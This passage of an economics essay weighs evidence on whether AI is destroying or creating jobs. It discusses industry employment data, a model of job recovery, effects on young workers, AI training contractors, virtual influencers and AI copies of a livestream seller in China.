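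A preference for human providers could also keep people in work, though Restrepo doubts that it will in medicine. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and surely most would not. His argument is weaker for services that people value because a human performs them. People still pay to watch humans play chess, for example, although programs have beaten the best players for decades.

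The number of jobs such a preference supports depends on how many customers each worker can serve. A carer looks after a few people at a time, so a strong preference for human carers would support millions of jobs. Influencers would be fewer because each needs a large audience. Suppose 270 million American adults each watch creators for two hours a day, and a creator needs 1,000 hours of viewing a day to make a living. Viewers could support 540,000 creators if they spread their time evenly, but they don't, so the actual number would be lower.

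Autor and colleagues give a different reason for hope, which is that new work requires new expertise. Expertise earns money only if it is both necessary and scarce, and in a new field few people have it. They see this as the main way new work has offset automation. The offset was incomplete even before recent AI, as labour's share of American income has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s. To earn money, expertise must also be scarce among machines, and an AI system that learns a new skill can pass it to a million copies.

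### What has happened so far

Esposito and Zhang looked for AI's effects in official job figures for 72 American industries, from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to early 2026. They compared industries by exposure, meaning the share of their workers' activity that language models could affect. Both work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work.

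They separated jobs at existing workplaces from jobs at new ones because they expect AI to affect the two at different times. A company that already answers customers' questions can use AI to cut staff hours quickly. Someone who uses AI to start a business still has to finish the product and find buyers before hiring anyone. Computing followed a similar pattern. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.8 million American jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million.

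Exposure made no clear difference to either group. At existing workplaces, jobs fell by 14.7 percent of 2019 employment in industries with fairly high exposure and by 12.5 percent in those with fairly low exposure. The estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure is a loss of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 4.8.

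Esposito and Zhang also built a model of an economy in which AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient and new products easier to start. The table shows what happens to paid hours.

| Assumption | Largest fall | Recovery | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain, existing products expand at once | 0.07% | 4.1 years | +0.27% |
| Sudden gain, existing products expand slowly | 4.58% | 3.0 years | +0.32% |
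| Gain spreads over seven years, existing products expand slowly | 0.23% | 6.8 years | +0.32% |

They think the last row is closest to the actual pace of adoption. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for work, but only 24 percent of businesses with employees used AI by October.

A fall of 0.23 percent is far too small to show up in figures with errors of several points. The official data would therefore look flat whether AI was slowly cutting and creating jobs, as the model predicts, or had no effect on employment. The data are evidence against a sudden loss of 4.6 percent.

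The recovery in the model does not answer Susskind's argument either, because the model has a single improvement in AI, after which people keep a share of the tasks in every new product. If AI kept improving and took over those tasks too, the recovery might never come. The recovery also depends on how people respond to being richer. If they have a stronger taste for leisure, paid hours in the model are still 0.52 percent below their starting level after 15 years.

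Figures for narrower groups of workers show larger changes. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs put the relative fall at 20 percent by August 2026, and at 7 percent for workers of all ages. A Danish study, by contrast, ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after adoption. These findings can all be true, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of any industry's workforce.

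Revelio found that the number of people in AI-related roles also grew, rising by 19 percent from November 2022, compared with 3 percent in all other roles. These percentages make the contribution of AI-related roles to job growth look larger than it was. If those roles were 1 percent of jobs at the start, they would have added about one job for every 16 added elsewhere.

Company announcements are harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026) reports that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said AI had created 13 job categories there that did not exist two years earlier. Those categories could cover 13 people or several hundred, and some may be old jobs with "AI" added to the title, as with many advertised jobs related to prompt engineering.

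AI companies now pay many experts to write and grade examples for their models. Esposito and Zhang cite a report that one supplier pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Over a year, that would cover about 21,000 jobs at average American pay. Few people predicted this work ten years ago, so it supports the optimists' first two premises. But its purpose is to teach machines to do what the contractors can do, so it is a questionable example of work that will last.

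The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) projects 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 and the loss of 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. Those totals reflect ageing populations and the move to clean energy as well as technology. Many of the growing jobs are familiar ones, such as delivery driver, carer and farmworker. The projection could therefore prove right even if AI creates no new occupations.

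### Influencers who don't exist

Influencing is a useful test of whether people will keep doing the work in a new occupation, because followers supposedly care who is talking to them. A Los Angeles start-up introduced Lil Miquela, a computer-generated character, on Instagram in 2016, and she has advertised for Prada and Calvin Klein. In 2023 The Clueless, an agency in Barcelona, created a pink-haired model called Aitana López because it was tired of projects falling through over problems with human models. The agency's founder said that López earned about €3,000 a month on average and up to €10,000.

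These characters show that some advertisers will pay for endorsements from people who don't exist. They are weak evidence that real people are losing work. The earnings figures come from an agency with a reason to advertise its success, and designers and writers still had to invent the characters and run their accounts. A few famous cases also don't show how many similar accounts failed.

AI can help human creators as well as compete with them. It can edit a video, translate it or suggest a script, which saves time but does not enlarge the audience. If 1,000 creators each make ten videos a month and share a million hours of viewing, each video gets an average of 100 hours. If AI lets each creator make 40 videos, each video gets 25 hours, but the average creator still gets 1,000. If computer-generated accounts then attract a fifth of the viewing, the average human creator gets 800 hours.

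A Chinese example is more worrying for influencers. In June 2025 the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and a co-host used AI copies of themselves to sell goods in a livestream on a shopping platform owned by the search company Baidu. Baidu said the copies sold 55 million yuan (about $7.65 million) of goods in over six hours. It also said they brought in more orders for several kinds of product than Luo himself had in an earlier, shorter session. One broadcast is weak evidence, especially since Baidu both reported the results and sells the technology.

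Still, viewers apparently bought from a machine because it looked and sounded like somebody they already knew. They still wanted a particular person, but that person no longer had to do the work. If this becomes common, a star could use such a machine to sell all night in ten languages, and the lesser-known sellers who used to fill those hours would be most at risk.
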